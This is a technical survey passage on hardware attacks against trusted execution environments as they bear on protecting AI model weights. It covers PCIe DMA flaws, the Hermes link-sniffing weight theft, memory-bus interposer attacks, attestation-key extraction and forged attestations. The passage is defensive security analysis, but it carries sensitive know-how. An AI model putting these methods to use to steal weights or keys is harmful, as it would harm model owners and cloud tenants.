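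Two Riot Games employees found the flaw. Game companies study DMA because some players cheat by reading a game's memory with a PCIe card. ASRock, ASUS, Gigabyte and MSI confirmed that some of their products were affected, and Gigabyte rated the flaw as medium severity. ASUS told owners to install the update and also change a firmware setting. Supermicro, a large server maker, said its firmware was not affected. CERT/CC listed the status of Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Lenovo as unknown when it last revised the advisory, on 22 December.

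The affected products that ASUS and Gigabyte list are mainly desktop and workstation boards, so the flaw is more relevant to weights on a workstation than to weights in a data centre. Disk encryption offers little protection if a card can plant code before the user unlocks the disk, because that code can capture the key when the disk is unlocked. An attacker gains much less from the same attack on a server with a TEE, because no confidential virtual machine is running that early and the TEE is already designed on the assumption that the host's operating system is hostile.

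### Private memory in a TEE

The IOMMU protects the operating system from devices, but the operating system writes the tables that determine which memory each device can access. A cloud operator who wanted to read a customer's memory could add an entry that gave a device access to it.

A TEE takes this decision away from the operator. The processor keeps its own record of which pages are private to a confidential virtual machine and enforces it whatever the IOMMU's tables permit. As Gu and colleagues explain, the design treats ordinary devices as untrusted and denies them direct access to private memory. A device that tries to read private memory gets ciphertext or nothing useful, depending on the processor. An attacker also cannot use a device to plant chosen code there, because the processor either refuses the write or detects the damage later. A correctly built TEE should therefore prevent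 a PCILeech card or a malicious network card from reading weights in its private memory.

The confidential virtual machine exchanges data with any device through encrypted staging buffers in shared memory, as it does when it sends weights to the GPU. Network and disk traffic use ordinary software encryption. An attacker who reads these buffers through DMA gets only ciphertext.

Thunderclap suggests that weaknesses may remain in the drivers inside the virtual machine. These drivers read shared memory that a hostile host can change at any time, and most are based on drivers designed for a trusted host and device. A flaw in one could let the host get into the virtual machine without breaking any encryption.

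The staging buffer also limits speed. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB per second on a B200, while a full-width PCIe 5.0 connection can carry about 63 GB per second in each direction. The measured rate was low because the encryption was done in software. Only about one processor core's worth of encryption ran for each GPU at a time, and one core could encrypt at most about 13.9 GB per second. Spreading the transfers over 16 threads reduced the rate to 5.4 GB per second.

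### Admitting a device to the TEE

A newer scheme lets a device use private memory directly once it has proved its identity. PCI-SIG, the industry group behind PCIe, defined two standards for this. Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) encrypts packets in hardware at each end of the link. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) governs how a device joins a confidential virtual machine:

1. A trusted component of the processor's TEE opens a secure session with the device and collects its certificates and firmware measurements.
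2. The two ends set up keys for IDE, and their PCIe ports begin encrypting packets.
3. The trusted component locks the device's configuration. If the host changes a protected setting afterwards, the device leaves its trusted state.
4. The confidential virtual machine checks the evidence and decides whether to accept the device.
5. The processor then lets requests marked as trusted from that device reach the virtual machine's private memory.

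The weights then no longer need a staging buffer, and dedicated circuits take over the AES-GCM encryption from NVIDIA's driver.

In exchange, the virtual machine has to trust the device much more. An ordinary card that misbehaves can read only ciphertext, but a card admitted through TDISP can read any private memory that the virtual machine opens to it. An attacker who extracted a device's attestation key with one of the fault attacks described earlier might be able to use it to get a fake device admitted. It is therefore safer for the virtual machine to admit only the devices it needs, such as the GPU, and keep network and storage cards outside.

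Intel calls its version TDX Connect. Intel announced hardware support on its Xeon 6 processors with Performance-cores, but noted that customers would also need devices and host software that supported it. NVIDIA advertises Blackwell as the first GPU that can work this way. Adoption has been slow. Asad and Grunseid's measurements, published in June 2026, used a Xeon 6 processor and B200 GPUs and still relied on staging buffers. Their machine ran version 2.0.14 of the TDX module, the trusted software that manages Intel's confidential virtual machines. Intel (2025) said in a December advisory that it expected the first production release of TDX Connect to come with version 2.1.

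### Flaws in PCIe link encryption

That advisory concerned three flaws in the IDE standard, which The Hacker News (2025) credits to four Intel employees. IDE should prevent an attacker on the link from reading, changing or replaying packets. As CERT/CC's *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification* (2025) and AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* (2025) describe them, the flaws let a receiver accept genuine packets at the wrong time or in the wrong place:

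- **Reordering (CVE-2025-9612):** an attacker can change the order of some packets without detection, so the receiver processes old data as though it were current.
- **Reused tags (CVE-2025-9613):** a device gives up waiting for a reply and uses the same tag for a new request. If the old reply then arrives, the device can mistake it for the answer to the new request.
- **Leftover writes (CVE-2025-9614):** when a device moves from one virtual machine to another, a delayed write from the first can take effect in the second.

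None of the flaws reveals the encryption key or lets an eavesdropper on the link decrypt the packets. They mainly threaten integrity, the only kind of effect CERT/CC describes, but AMD warns that the second and third could also compromise confidentiality by delivering data to the wrong virtual machine.

Intel and AMD both rate all three as low severity, with a score of 1.8 out of 10 on the current scale. Intel says the attack is highly complex and requires privileged control of the host's software. A TEE is meant to withstand an attacker with that control, but the low rating still seems fair for model weights, because the attacker would have to steer useful data into a virtual machine they controlled, and none of the advisories describes anyone doing so.

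Intel lists its Xeon 6 processors with Performance-cores as affected, and AMD believes its EPYC 9005 series may be. NVIDIA told CERT/CC that its products are not affected. PCI-SIG has drafted a change to the standard, and manufacturers are expected to supply firmware and hardware updates. Fortunately, Intel published its advisory before the production release of TDX Connect.

### Hermes and listening on the link

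An attacker who uses DMA has to send requests, which the IOMMU or the TEE can refuse. An attacker can also record the packets that pass over the link between the processor and GPU. Access controls don't stop this because the attacker sends no requests, but encrypting the traffic keeps the attacker from reading it.

*Hermes Attack* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) showed how much an attacker can learn from an unencrypted link. In its scenario, a company sells its model inside a computer that the customer keeps on site, and the customer wants to copy the model to avoid the yearly licence fee. The company has protected the processor's side with measures such as secure boot, disk encryption and a TEE, and nobody else can use the GPU, but traffic between the processor and the GPU is in plaintext. The team placed a commercial protocol analyser, which engineers use to diagnose PCIe faults, between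 the GPU and the motherboard.

The recorded traffic was hard to interpret. NVIDIA does not document its command formats, packets often arrived out of order, and only 1% to 2% of them helped with the reconstruction. The traffic also had no labels showing which kind of layer the GPU was computing. The researchers therefore first ran models they already knew. Each kind of layer uses its own small GPU programs, so they built a database that matched these programs to layer types and recorded where each type's settings appeared.

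They then ran the victim model on a single image, recorded the traffic and looked up its GPU programs in the database. This gave them the layers and their settings, from which they could calculate how many weights to look for. For a convolutional layer, a common type in image models, the number is

filter width × filter height × input channels × output channels.

For example, a layer with 3 × 3 filters, 64 input channels and 64 output channels has 3 × 3 × 64 × 64 = 36,864 weights. The team used this calculation to find where each layer's weights ended, because large transfers did not include their length.

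The attack recovered all three image-recognition models that the researchers tried, on each of three consumer GPUs:

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy of the original | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST model (handwritten digits) | 544,522 | 98.25% | 98.25% |
| VGG16 | 15,001,418 | 93.59% | 93.59% |
| ResNet-20 | 274,442 | 91.45% | 91.45% |

Each reconstruction took between 5 and 17 minutes, and the reconstructed models matched the originals' accuracy on 10,000 test images. This is expected because the attack copies the weights themselves. Attackers who instead train an imitation on a model's answers usually get a less accurate copy.

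A model with a trillion parameters is about 67,000 times larger than the VGG16 in these tests. The analyser could store 4 GB of traffic in each direction, and a larger version of VGG16, at about 500 MB, produced slightly more than that. If eight GPUs shared a terabyte of weights equally, each link would carry 125 GB, about twice the 64 GB capacity of the larger analyser that Zhu and colleagues mention. They suggest recording different parts of a model in separate runs. Limited storage would therefore slow the attacker but be unlikely to stop someone who controlled the machine.

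On a server that keeps the whole model in GPU memory, the weights normally cross PCIe only when the model loads. An attacker who starts listening later sees inputs, outputs and commands instead. But installing an analyser usually requires switching the server off, and the weights cross the link again after it restarts.

Zhu and colleagues named encryption as the first defence, which the GPUs they tested could not do but NVIDIA's confidential mode now provides. Hermes finds the GPU programs, settings and weights by reading the contents of packets, and with encryption on, an analyser records ciphertext instead. The size and timing of transfers remain visible, and the H100 leaves some command information readable, so an attacker might still learn something about a model's structure. Gu and colleagues say only that encryption makes such reconstruction more challenging. The weights themselves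 should be much better protected, because an attacker would need the session keys to read them.

Link encryption protects the weights only if the operator turns it on. On a GPU server running in ordinary mode, the weights cross PCIe in plaintext even if the processor is running a TEE.

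## Reading and altering memory traffic with an interposer

The encryption on a server's memory bus is weaker than the AES-GCM encryption that NVIDIA uses on PCIe. It has no counter that advances at each write, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, and the processor cannot detect when old ciphertext is replayed. An attacker can exploit these weaknesses by placing an interposer between a memory module and its slot. Intel's first TEE had neither weakness.

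### Why server processors gave up freshness

The original version of SGX, for desktop and laptop processors, encrypted its protected memory and also gave it integrity and freshness. Integrity means the processor detects altered data, and freshness means memory returns the latest value written. Integrity checks alone do not provide freshness, because an old value still matches its old checksum.

To provide freshness, the processor kept a counter for each small block of memory and increased it at every write. It used the counter in both the encryption and the checksum, so an old block no longer matched the current counter. There were too many counters to fit on the chip, so most were stored in the memory modules, where an attacker could restore an old counter along with the old data. Intel therefore protected the counters with a tree of further counters, each covering eight on the level below,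 and kept the top level inside the processor.

The tree took up space, and it slowed the machine because reading one block could require several more reads to check the counters above it. According to *Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments Demystified* (2022), client SGX had 128 MB of protected memory, of which programs could usually use only 93.5 MB. Most of the rest held counters and checksums. When a program needed more, SGX moved pages out to ordinary memory and back. *A Comprehensive Benchmark Suite for Intel SGX* (2022) measured about 12,000 processor cycles to move one page out. At 3 GHz, moving a terabyte of weights out would take about 16 minutes on one core, not counting the time to move them back in.

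Cloud customers wanted to protect whole applications. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) puts the encrypted memory at 512 MB on later client processors and 1 TB on server hardware, which is 2,048 times as much. Each extra level of the tree multiplies the memory it can cover by eight, so Intel would have needed either four more levels or 2,048 times as many counters on the chip.

*Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025; first published by Intel in 2021) explains that Intel removed the tree instead, leaving only a small encryption delay on each memory access. Its comparison of the two versions lists the loss of integrity and replay protection against hardware attacks. It also warns that the new encryption keeps data confidential from an attacker who sees the ciphertext once, but not from one who watches the ciphertext as the data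 changes. Researchers demonstrated an attack of the second kind on SGX in 2025.

Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP also encrypt memory without a tree of counters.

### How repeated ciphertext reveals repeated data

These processors use deterministic memory encryption, in which the same data at the same address under the same key always gives the same ciphertext. The usual method, AES-XTS, encrypts memory in blocks of 16 bytes. For a block of data *P*, it computes

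*C* = *E*(*P* ⊕ *T*) ⊕ *T*,

where *E* is AES encryption with the memory key, ⊕ combines two values bit by bit, and *T* is a value called a tweak. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, explains that the tweak depends on the physical address. Equal data at two different addresses therefore looks different, but nothing in the formula changes between one write and the next at the same address.

In this toy example, each value and each ciphertext is one byte. The attacker can see the address and the ciphertext but not the data.

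| Write | Address | Data | Deterministic ciphertext | Ciphertext with a new random input each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | 7C | 7C |
| 2 | A | 5 | E1 | 09 |
| 3 | A | 0 | 7C | B4 |
| 4 | B | 0 | 3F | D2 |
| 5 | A | 5 | E1 | 56 |

With deterministic encryption, the attacker can tell that writes 1 and 3 stored the same value, as did writes 2 and 5. If they also know the program clears address A when it starts, they know write 3 stored a zero. They have started a dictionary for address A without breaking AES or learning the memory key. The dictionary is useful when a program stores one of a few possible values there and the choice depends on a secret.

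An attack that only records traffic this way is passive. In an active attack, the interposer or an altered memory module also changes where data goes, which lets the attacker corrupt data or replay old values.

### Recording the bus with WireTap and TEE.fail

Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published a passive attack called WireTap in October 2025. They placed an interposer on the DDR4 memory of an Intel server and recorded the encrypted traffic with a logic analyser, an instrument that captures digital signals. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the researchers extracted an SGX attestation key from a machine "in fully trusted status". The key belonged to the quoting enclave, an Intel program that signs attestations for other enclaves.

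Later that month, the same group published TEE.fail, which works on DDR5, the faster memory in current servers. Chuang, Seto and colleagues tested it on Intel's fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and AMD's Zen 5 server processors. They built the equipment for less than $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

The attacker also needs control of the operating system. A dishonest server operator already has it, but an intruder with only physical access would have to break into the software as well.

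Chuang and colleagues used that control to overcome the limits of their equipment. Intel requires at least eight DDR5 modules for SGX or TDX, which gives 16 memory channels, and the interposer could observe only one. The team worked out which addresses used that channel and made the operating system place the data of interest there. Data held in the processor's caches doesn't cross the memory bus, so they forced it out to memory. They also controlled the victim's progress closely enough to know which operation they were recording.

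### From a table lookup to a private key

The team's main target was software that creates elliptic-curve signatures. For each signature, the software picks a new secret number *k* and multiplies a public point *P* on the curve by it, which means adding *P* to itself *k* times. Nobody knows a practical way to recover *k* from the result. Because *k* typically has 256 bits, doing the additions one by one would take far too long, so many programs calculate the 16 values from 0*P* to 15*P* and then process *k* four bits at a time.

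Suppose *k* is 14,963. In groups of four bits, it is 3, 10, 7, 3. At each step, the program multiplies its running total by 16 and adds an entry from the table:

| Four bits of *k* | Table entry | Running total | Ciphertext of the entry on the bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3*P* | 3*P* | C4 |
| 10 | 10*P* | 58*P* | 1B |
| 7 | 7*P* | 935*P* | 8E |
| 3 | 3*P* | 14,963*P* | C4 |

A careful program reads all 16 entries at every step and keeps only the one it needs, so an observer can't tell from the addresses which entry that was. But the program copies the chosen entry to the same working location each time, and deterministic encryption always produces the same ciphertext for the same entry there. Chuang and colleagues built a dictionary of ciphertexts for the table entries and matched each lookup to it, recovering *k* four bits at a time. A 256-bit *k* takes 64 lookups, and the team needed to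 record only one signature.

The repetitions alone would reveal most of *k*. Even without a dictionary, an attacker would know which of the 64 lookups used the same entry. There are at most 16!, or about 21 trillion, ways to match 16 ciphertexts to 16 entries. A computer could try them all, which would be infeasible for the 2²⁵⁶ possible values of *k*.

The private key follows from *k* with simple arithmetic. In ECDSA, a standard elliptic-curve signature scheme, a signature consists of two numbers, *r* and *s*. The signer calculates

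*s* = (*h* + *rd*) / *k*,

where *h* is a hash of the message and *d* is the private key. All the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after dividing by a fixed public number. Anyone who knows *k* can rearrange the equation:

*d* = (*sk* − *h*) / *r*.

Suppose the public number is 23, with *h* = 4, *r* = 7, *s* = 18 and *k* = 5. Then *sk* − *h* is 86, which leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 23. Dividing by 7 is the same as multiplying by 10 here, because 7 × 10 = 70, which leaves a remainder of 1. The private key is therefore the remainder of 17 × 10 = 170, which is 9.

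### Keys recovered from Intel and AMD processors

Chuang and colleagues extracted Intel's Provisioning Certification Key from a fully updated machine whose attestation status was trusted. This key certifies the keys that sign attestations, and both SGX and TDX depend on it. An enclave supplied by Intel uses the key in main memory. With the key, an attacker can sign attestations for software that is not running in a TEE.

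The AMD result was narrower. The team extracted the tenant's signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, running inside a confidential virtual machine. This method does not reach AMD's own attestation key, which stays in the Secure Processor and does not cross the memory bus during signing. Attackers have reached AMD's attestation secrets in other ways, through the voltage glitch described earlier and through a software attack on an older generation in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026).

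The AMD machine had ciphertext hiding, which AMD added after earlier software attacks. This feature prevents the host from reading a virtual machine's encrypted memory and comparing ciphertexts. It has no effect on the bus, where an interposer reads the same ciphertexts.

### Making two addresses reach one cell

Active attacks on memory use aliasing, in which two addresses refer to the same physical cell. A processor controls access to memory by checking addresses. If it protects one address but not its alias, an attacker can use the alias to reach the protected data.

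In *BadRAM*, De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues (2025) created aliases without an interposer. Every memory module has a small chip that reports the module's size to the computer at startup. The researchers used about $10 of equipment to change the chip's contents so that it reported a size larger than the module's actual size.

A module with eight cells, numbered 000 to 111 in binary, might report that it has 16. The processor then uses four-digit addresses, but the module ignores the first digit, so addresses 0011 and 1011 both reach cell 011. If a confidential virtual machine owns 0011, the processor denies the host access to that address. The host can still reach the same cell through 1011, which appears to be free.

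The host sees only ciphertext through the alias, but it can save that ciphertext and write it back later. When the virtual machine reads address 0011 again, the old data decrypts correctly because the address and key are the same. Without a freshness check, the virtual machine uses the old value.

BadRAM defeated attestation on SEV-SNP. The processor holds the hash of a virtual machine's initial image in encrypted memory before signing it. Kowatek's *AMD's trusted execution environment blown wide open by new BadRAM attack* explains that an attacker can save the encrypted hash of a genuine virtual machine, start an altered one and replace its hash with the saved one. The processor then signs a statement that the genuine image is running. An owner's key service would accept the statement and could send the storage key to a virtual machine with a back door.

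BadRAM did not work on server SGX or TDX. *Rogue Memory* attributes this to trusted firmware that looks for aliases in protected memory at startup, and to extra bits in the memory modules that record which locations are protected.

Johnson and colleagues explain that Intel uses one bit of the error-correction data already stored in server memory to mark each line that SGX has written. If ordinary software reads a marked line through an alias, it gets a fixed value instead of the ciphertext. If SGX reads an unmarked line, the processor treats this as an attack and disables SGX. The mark cannot expose an alias between two protected addresses, because both carry it. For that case, Johnson and colleagues wrote that "there is no hardware we can add" to detect aliases while the machine runs, and Intel relied on the startup check alone.

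### Battering RAM and the startup check

AMD responded to BadRAM with firmware that also checks for aliases at startup. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham then built Battering RAM, an interposer for DDR4 memory that passes every signal through unchanged while the machine starts. After the check, the attacker flips a switch on the board to alter addresses on their way to the memory module, which creates the aliases. KU Leuven says the board cost less than 50 euros.

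On server SGX, Battering RAM gave the researchers access to plaintext. Intel acknowledges that they could read and write any SGX-protected memory, which could expose attestation keys. The attack exploited another simplification in SGX, which encrypts all enclaves with the same key. If the interposer returns ciphertext from a victim's enclave at an address that now belongs to the attacker's enclave, the processor decrypts it for the attacker.

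SEV-SNP gives each virtual machine its own key, so this method of obtaining the plaintext does not work there. Battering RAM instead made the attestation attack from BadRAM possible again, despite AMD's firmware fix.

| Attack | Method | Memory | Equipment | Result on Intel | Result on AMD SEV-SNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | Altered module reports a false size | DDR4 and DDR5 | About $10 | Blocked on server SGX and TDX | Altered virtual machine passes attestation |
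| Battering RAM | Interposer redirects addresses | DDR4 | About $50 | Reads and writes SGX memory | Altered virtual machine passes attestation |
| WireTap | Interposer records traffic | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | SGX attestation key | Not attacked |
| TEE.fail | Interposer records traffic | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Key that certifies SGX and TDX attestations | Tenant's signing keys |

The cheapest attacks work differently from the expensive ones. Redirecting an address requires only a way to change one signal, whereas an instrument that records a fast bus has to capture every signal accurately. BadRAM does not require the attacker to leave anything on the bus, and *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* notes that some attacks on the memory system can be carried out entirely in software.

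### Why attackers go after keys instead of weights

None of these experiments copied a model. A passive attacker can recognise a block of data only after learning what its ciphertext stands for, and a 16-byte block holding 16 one-byte weights has 2¹²⁸ possible values. Weights also stay the same after loading, so the bus carries the same ciphertext each time the processor reads them again, and the attacker learns nothing new.

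The interposer also observes only one of 16 memory channels. If the server spreads a terabyte of weights evenly across them, 62.5 GB passes through that channel, all of it encrypted. Once the weights are in a GPU's HBM, a memory-slot interposer cannot reach them.

An active attacker could in principle read plaintext weights from an SGX enclave one page at a time. A terabyte is about 244 million pages, so copying it would take almost three days even at an assumed 1,000 pages a second. And large models are more likely to run in a confidential virtual machine, where Battering RAM has not given attackers direct access to plaintext.

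Even the 32-byte storage key is a poor direct target for a passive attack. It is random, so its two 16-byte blocks look like any other ciphertext once encrypted, and modern processors have AES instructions that do not use secret data to choose which memory to read. Public-key software is more vulnerable because it often handles a secret a few bits at a time.

Key release commonly depends on such software, because the owner's service encrypts the storage key with the virtual machine's public key. An attacker who recovers the matching private key from the memory bus could decrypt the storage key, then use it to decrypt a copy of the weights file on any machine, without recording any weights from the bus.

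Chuang and colleagues carried out a very similar attack on Secret Network, a blockchain system that runs contracts inside SGX and whose validating machines all share a master key. They recovered the private key that one machine used for key exchange and used it to obtain the master key. The attack did not involve Intel's attestation keys, so protecting them would not have prevented it. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to stealing a model's storage key, although the program and the key-exchange software would differ.

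### Remedies and their costs

Adding a new random input to the encryption at every write would stop an attacker from matching ciphertexts. The processor would have to store that input to decrypt the data later. If each 64-byte line of memory needed an 8-byte input, a terabyte of data would require another 125 GB. But an active attacker could still restore the old data and the old input together.

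Checksums catch data that an attacker has altered or moved from another address. Intel offers an integrity mode for its memory encryption on fifth-generation Xeon processors and on Xeon 6 processors with Performance-cores, and says the mode gives additional protection against aliasing attacks such as Battering RAM. It should make such attacks harder, but a checksum without a protected counter cannot reject an old value replayed at its original address, and an attacker can still see when ciphertext repeats. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) lists both processor families among those the passive attack covers.

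A tree of counters would defeat both replay and ciphertext matching, as it did in client SGX. Its performance overhead depends heavily on how software uses memory. The overhead should be lower for model inference than for general computing because inference reads the weights constantly and almost never changes them. A processor could use one counter for a large region of weights instead of one for every 64 bytes, which would make the tree much smaller. The virtual machine's other memory, including its keys, changes often and would still need finer-grained protection.

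Even a complete tree does not hide which addresses the processor uses. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019), Lee, Jung and colleagues used an interposer to track the unencrypted addresses from client SGX and learned about the victim's data from the access pattern. For a large model, the pattern might reveal its structure or which parts of it were used for a request, but would not reveal the values of the weights.

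When memory is inside the processor's package, there is no slot for an interposer. An attacker would have to open the package and tap far smaller connections, as with HBM on a GPU. But the manufacturer fixes the capacity when it builds the package, and even a B200 could not hold a terabyte of weights. A server could instead keep only its most sensitive data in a small amount of internal memory and leave the rest in ordinary modules. AMD already protects its attestation key this way, but TEE.fail's result against OpenSSL shows that tenants' keys need the same protection.

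Memory modules could also help protect memory traffic. *YAVIN* (2026), a proposal for memory that performs its own computation, places security hardware in both the processor and the memory. The two share cryptographic state and authenticate their messages, so their security does not depend on the bus between them. PCIe link encryption works on a similar principle. A server would need new processors and memory modules to use such a design.

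On existing machines, a program can reduce the exposure by combining a sensitive value with a new random number before storing it, so that the same value no longer produces the same ciphertext. Developers would have to do this everywhere a program handles a secret in small pieces, and one missed variable could expose the secret. This is a reasonable precaution for the short program that receives the storage key, but it is much less practical for a whole virtual machine.

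### Hardware and attacks in 2026

Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update could not change the memory encryption on current processors. The researchers expect attacks on the memory bus to remain possible for the foreseeable future. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation because it considers physical attacks out of scope.

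New processors had apparently not changed this by September 2026, when Sakurai wrote that waiting for robust hardware fixes was "not realistic as of 2026". He notes that Intel had discontinued client SGX, the design that resisted these attacks, partly because of its performance. CCA, Arm's system for confidential virtual machines, was not yet available on production hardware when he ran his tests. His assessment is good evidence that the major server processors still lacked freshness, although he based it on the published designs and did not test every new chip.

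On DDR5, TEE.fail only records traffic. BadRAM's method of altering a module's reported size also works on DDR5 modules, but a check at startup can detect the aliases this creates. An interposer that created aliases after that check, as Battering RAM does on DDR4, would be a more serious threat to current servers. SecurityWeek reports that, according to the Battering RAM researchers, software and firmware updates cannot fix the weakness their attack exploits.

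Some of the engineering for a DDR5 version already exists. In *REFault*, Gloor, Jattke and Razavi built a low-cost interposer that changes DDR5 commands on their way to the memory while the machine runs. They designed it to study Rowhammer, an effect in which repeated access to one row of memory flips bits in neighbouring rows, and they did not attack a TEE. Their board fits the unbuffered modules common in desktop computers, while servers normally use modules with an extra chip that relays commands and addresses. An attacker would still have to adapt the board to server modules and redirect addresses reliably at full speed.

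## What a stolen attestation key allows

A thief can use an attestation key from one processor against owners whose machines they have never touched. The argument for this has three premises:

1. The owner's key service sends the storage key to any genuine chip that reports approved software.
2. The service treats a valid signature as proof that the chip is genuine and its report is true.
3. An attacker can extract the signing key from a chip they own.

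If all three hold, the attacker can write a report that describes approved software and sign it with the extracted key. The service encrypts the storage key with the public key in that report. The attacker generated that key pair, so they can decrypt the reply on an ordinary computer. If they also have a copy of the encrypted weights file, they can use the storage key to decrypt it without ever running a TEE.

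The experiments on AMD's Secure Processor and Intel's memory bus support the premise that attackers can extract attestation keys, and updates cannot fix the processors tested. An owner therefore has to change the key service's criteria for trusting a machine.

Owners differ most in how much they rely on attestation alone. Some blockchain networks let anyone join with a machine that passes attestation. A company serving its own model can also require requests to come from its private network or an authorised account, and a forged attestation report doesn't get an attacker past those checks.

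Researchers have already used stolen attestation keys against film copy protection. PowerDVD, which plays Ultra HD Blu-ray discs, relied on SGX to protect the keys that decrypt them. *SGX.Fail: How Stuff Gets eXposed* describes how researchers extracted attestation keys from an outdated computer and used them to obtain disc keys from PowerDVD's provisioning process. PowerDVD accepted outdated machines because requiring every customer to install firmware updates was impractical.

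### Intel's provisioning key

On an Intel server, several keys stand between the processor and the signed report, which Intel calls a quote. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, describe the sequence for TDX:

1. The quoting enclave generates an attestation key on the server.
2. It sends a hash of the public half to another Intel program, the provisioning certification enclave, which checks that the request came from a genuine enclave on the same machine.
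3. The provisioning certification enclave derives the Provisioning Certification Key from the processor's identity and the version of its security-critical components. It uses this key to certify the attestation key.
4. The quoting enclave signs quotes about confidential virtual machines with the attestation key.
5. The owner's verifier follows the signatures from the quote to the attestation key, then to the provisioning key, and finally to a certificate that Intel issued for that processor.

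The verifier does not observe step 2. It can confirm only that the provisioning key signed an attestation key, and relies on the enclave having done its check first. Chuang and colleagues extracted a provisioning key by recording the memory bus, then used it to certify their own attestation keys, which no quoting enclave had generated. They could then forge reports for both SGX and TDX and sign them on any computer.

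An update offers some protection against a stolen key, because the provisioning key changes with the version of the processor's components. If Intel requires a newer version and the owner rejects older ones, the stolen key stops working. But an attacker who still has the processor can probably install the update and extract the new key the same way, since the update doesn't change the memory encryption.

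### AMD's chain of versioned keys

In the first versions of SEV, each AMD processor had one permanent attestation key. Nobody could revoke it, so a thief could use it indefinitely. SEV-SNP introduced the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key, which depends on the firmware version. Buhren and Krachenfels worked out how the processor derives this key.

The processor starts with a 48-byte secret derived from its fuses and applies SHA-384, a hash function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Versions run from 0 to 255. If *s*₂₅₅ is the starting secret and *H* is the hash function, the secret for version *v* is

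*s*ᵥ = *H*²⁵⁵⁻ᵛ(*s*₂₅₅),

which means hashing the starting secret 255 − *v* times. For version 3, the processor hashes it 252 times, and for version 4, 251 times. Someone who steals the version 3 secret can hash it once more to get version 2, but would have to reverse the hash to get version 4.

This arrangement lets AMD recover from a flaw in its firmware. If version 3 leaks its secret, AMD can release version 4 and owners can refuse reports from older versions. Each version can derive the secrets of older ones because SEV-SNP allows an operator to report an older version for compatibility.

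In practice there are eight version numbers. Four were reserved for future use when Buhren and Krachenfels examined the scheme, and the others cover components such as the boot loader and the processor's microcode. The processor runs a separate chain for each number. It hashes the result of one chain again, with eight zero bytes in front, to get the start of the next. Even in the worst case this takes about 2,000 hashes, which a computer can do in milliseconds.

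The scheme fails if an attacker gets the secrets at the top of the chain. AMD's boot code reads the first version number from the header of the firmware it is about to start. Buhren and Krachenfels used a voltage glitch to make the boot code accept their own firmware, so they could put any number in that header. They chose 255, and the boot code passed secrets from the top of the chain to their firmware.

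The researchers used these to derive their Zen 3 processor's attestation key for every possible combination of versions, including versions AMD had not released. An attacker can therefore compute the matching key for whatever version an owner requires. As proof, the researchers published signatures over their paper's title, which anyone can check against public keys from AMD's server.

A forged AMD report can also expose a virtual machine that is already running. SEV-SNP lets a helper called a migration agent move a virtual machine between servers, and the agent receives the key that protects the machine's memory during the move. Buhren and Krachenfels explain that an attacker with a stolen attestation key could pass off a malicious agent as genuine, have the virtual machine moved to it and decrypt the memory. That memory may contain weights, which the attacker would get without contacting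 the owner's key service.

### Forged and borrowed attestations

The WireTap researchers carried out the whole attack on a blockchain. They joined Secret Network's test network with a forged attestation and received the network's master secret, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an article on Ethereum's research forum. The article also quotes the WireTap paper's advice to require further permission before trusting a new machine.

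Chuang and colleagues attacked systems that rely on TDX, including BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain. They showed that a dishonest operator could extract BuilderNet's configuration secrets and trade ahead of its users without detection.

The team also attacked dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running applications inside TDX. They used it to run a service for hosting programming notebooks and a front end for a large language model. Both passed attestation for NVIDIA's confidential computing even though their workloads ran without TEE protection. The CPU's quote was forged, and the GPU's attestation was genuine but came from a different computer.

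The verifier accepted this combination because it checked the CPU's and GPU's attestations separately. Intel describes the CPU and GPU as independent TEEs whose evidence a customer has to collect from two services. The GPU's report can show that a genuine GPU is running in confidential mode, but on its own it does not show which processor that GPU is serving.

Ordinarily, the CPU's quote covers the software in the confidential virtual machine, and the owner trusts that software to collect evidence from the GPU it is actually using. This is why *C8s* (2026), a design for running containers on confidential machines, calls the CPU "the attestation trust anchor". If the quote is forged, that software may not exist, and the attacker can take the GPU report from any suitable machine. Asking for a fresh report doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can forward the request to that machine and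 return its answer.

### Binding the CPU and GPU reports together

*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system in which the virtual machine collects the NVIDIA GPU's evidence and places it in the user-data field of the TDX quote, which the CPU then signs. That field has only 64 bytes, so it presumably holds a hash of the evidence. In this system, a key broker releases the disk key only after checking the combined attestation.

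This stops a dishonest host from substituting another GPU's report on its way to the verifier. It adds little overhead, and the owner doesn't have to trust anyone new. But it does not stop someone with a stolen Intel key, because they can write anything in the user-data field before signing.

The link would be stronger if the GPU signed a statement about the processor it is connected to. The attacker could then no longer use a report from a distant machine, but could still buy a GPU and connect it to their own server. Only the CPU's attestation would reveal that this server had no working TEE, and the attacker can forge that attestation with the stolen key. Binding the reports is therefore worthwhile against a dishonest host, but it does not solve the problem of a stolen CPU key.

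### Revocation

If the manufacturer learns that someone has stolen a key, it can add the key's certificate to a revocation list. Signatures made with the key remain mathematically valid, but a verifier that checks the list rejects them.

Chuang and colleagues built an automated bot that issued forged quotes using a genuine Intel key. In response, Intel updated its revocation lists and asked verifiers to use lists dated after 2 pm Pacific time on 9 November 2025. The sample verification tool supplied with the bot used a saved copy of the old list, so it kept accepting the forgeries. An owner's key service would also accept them if it kept an old list for too long.

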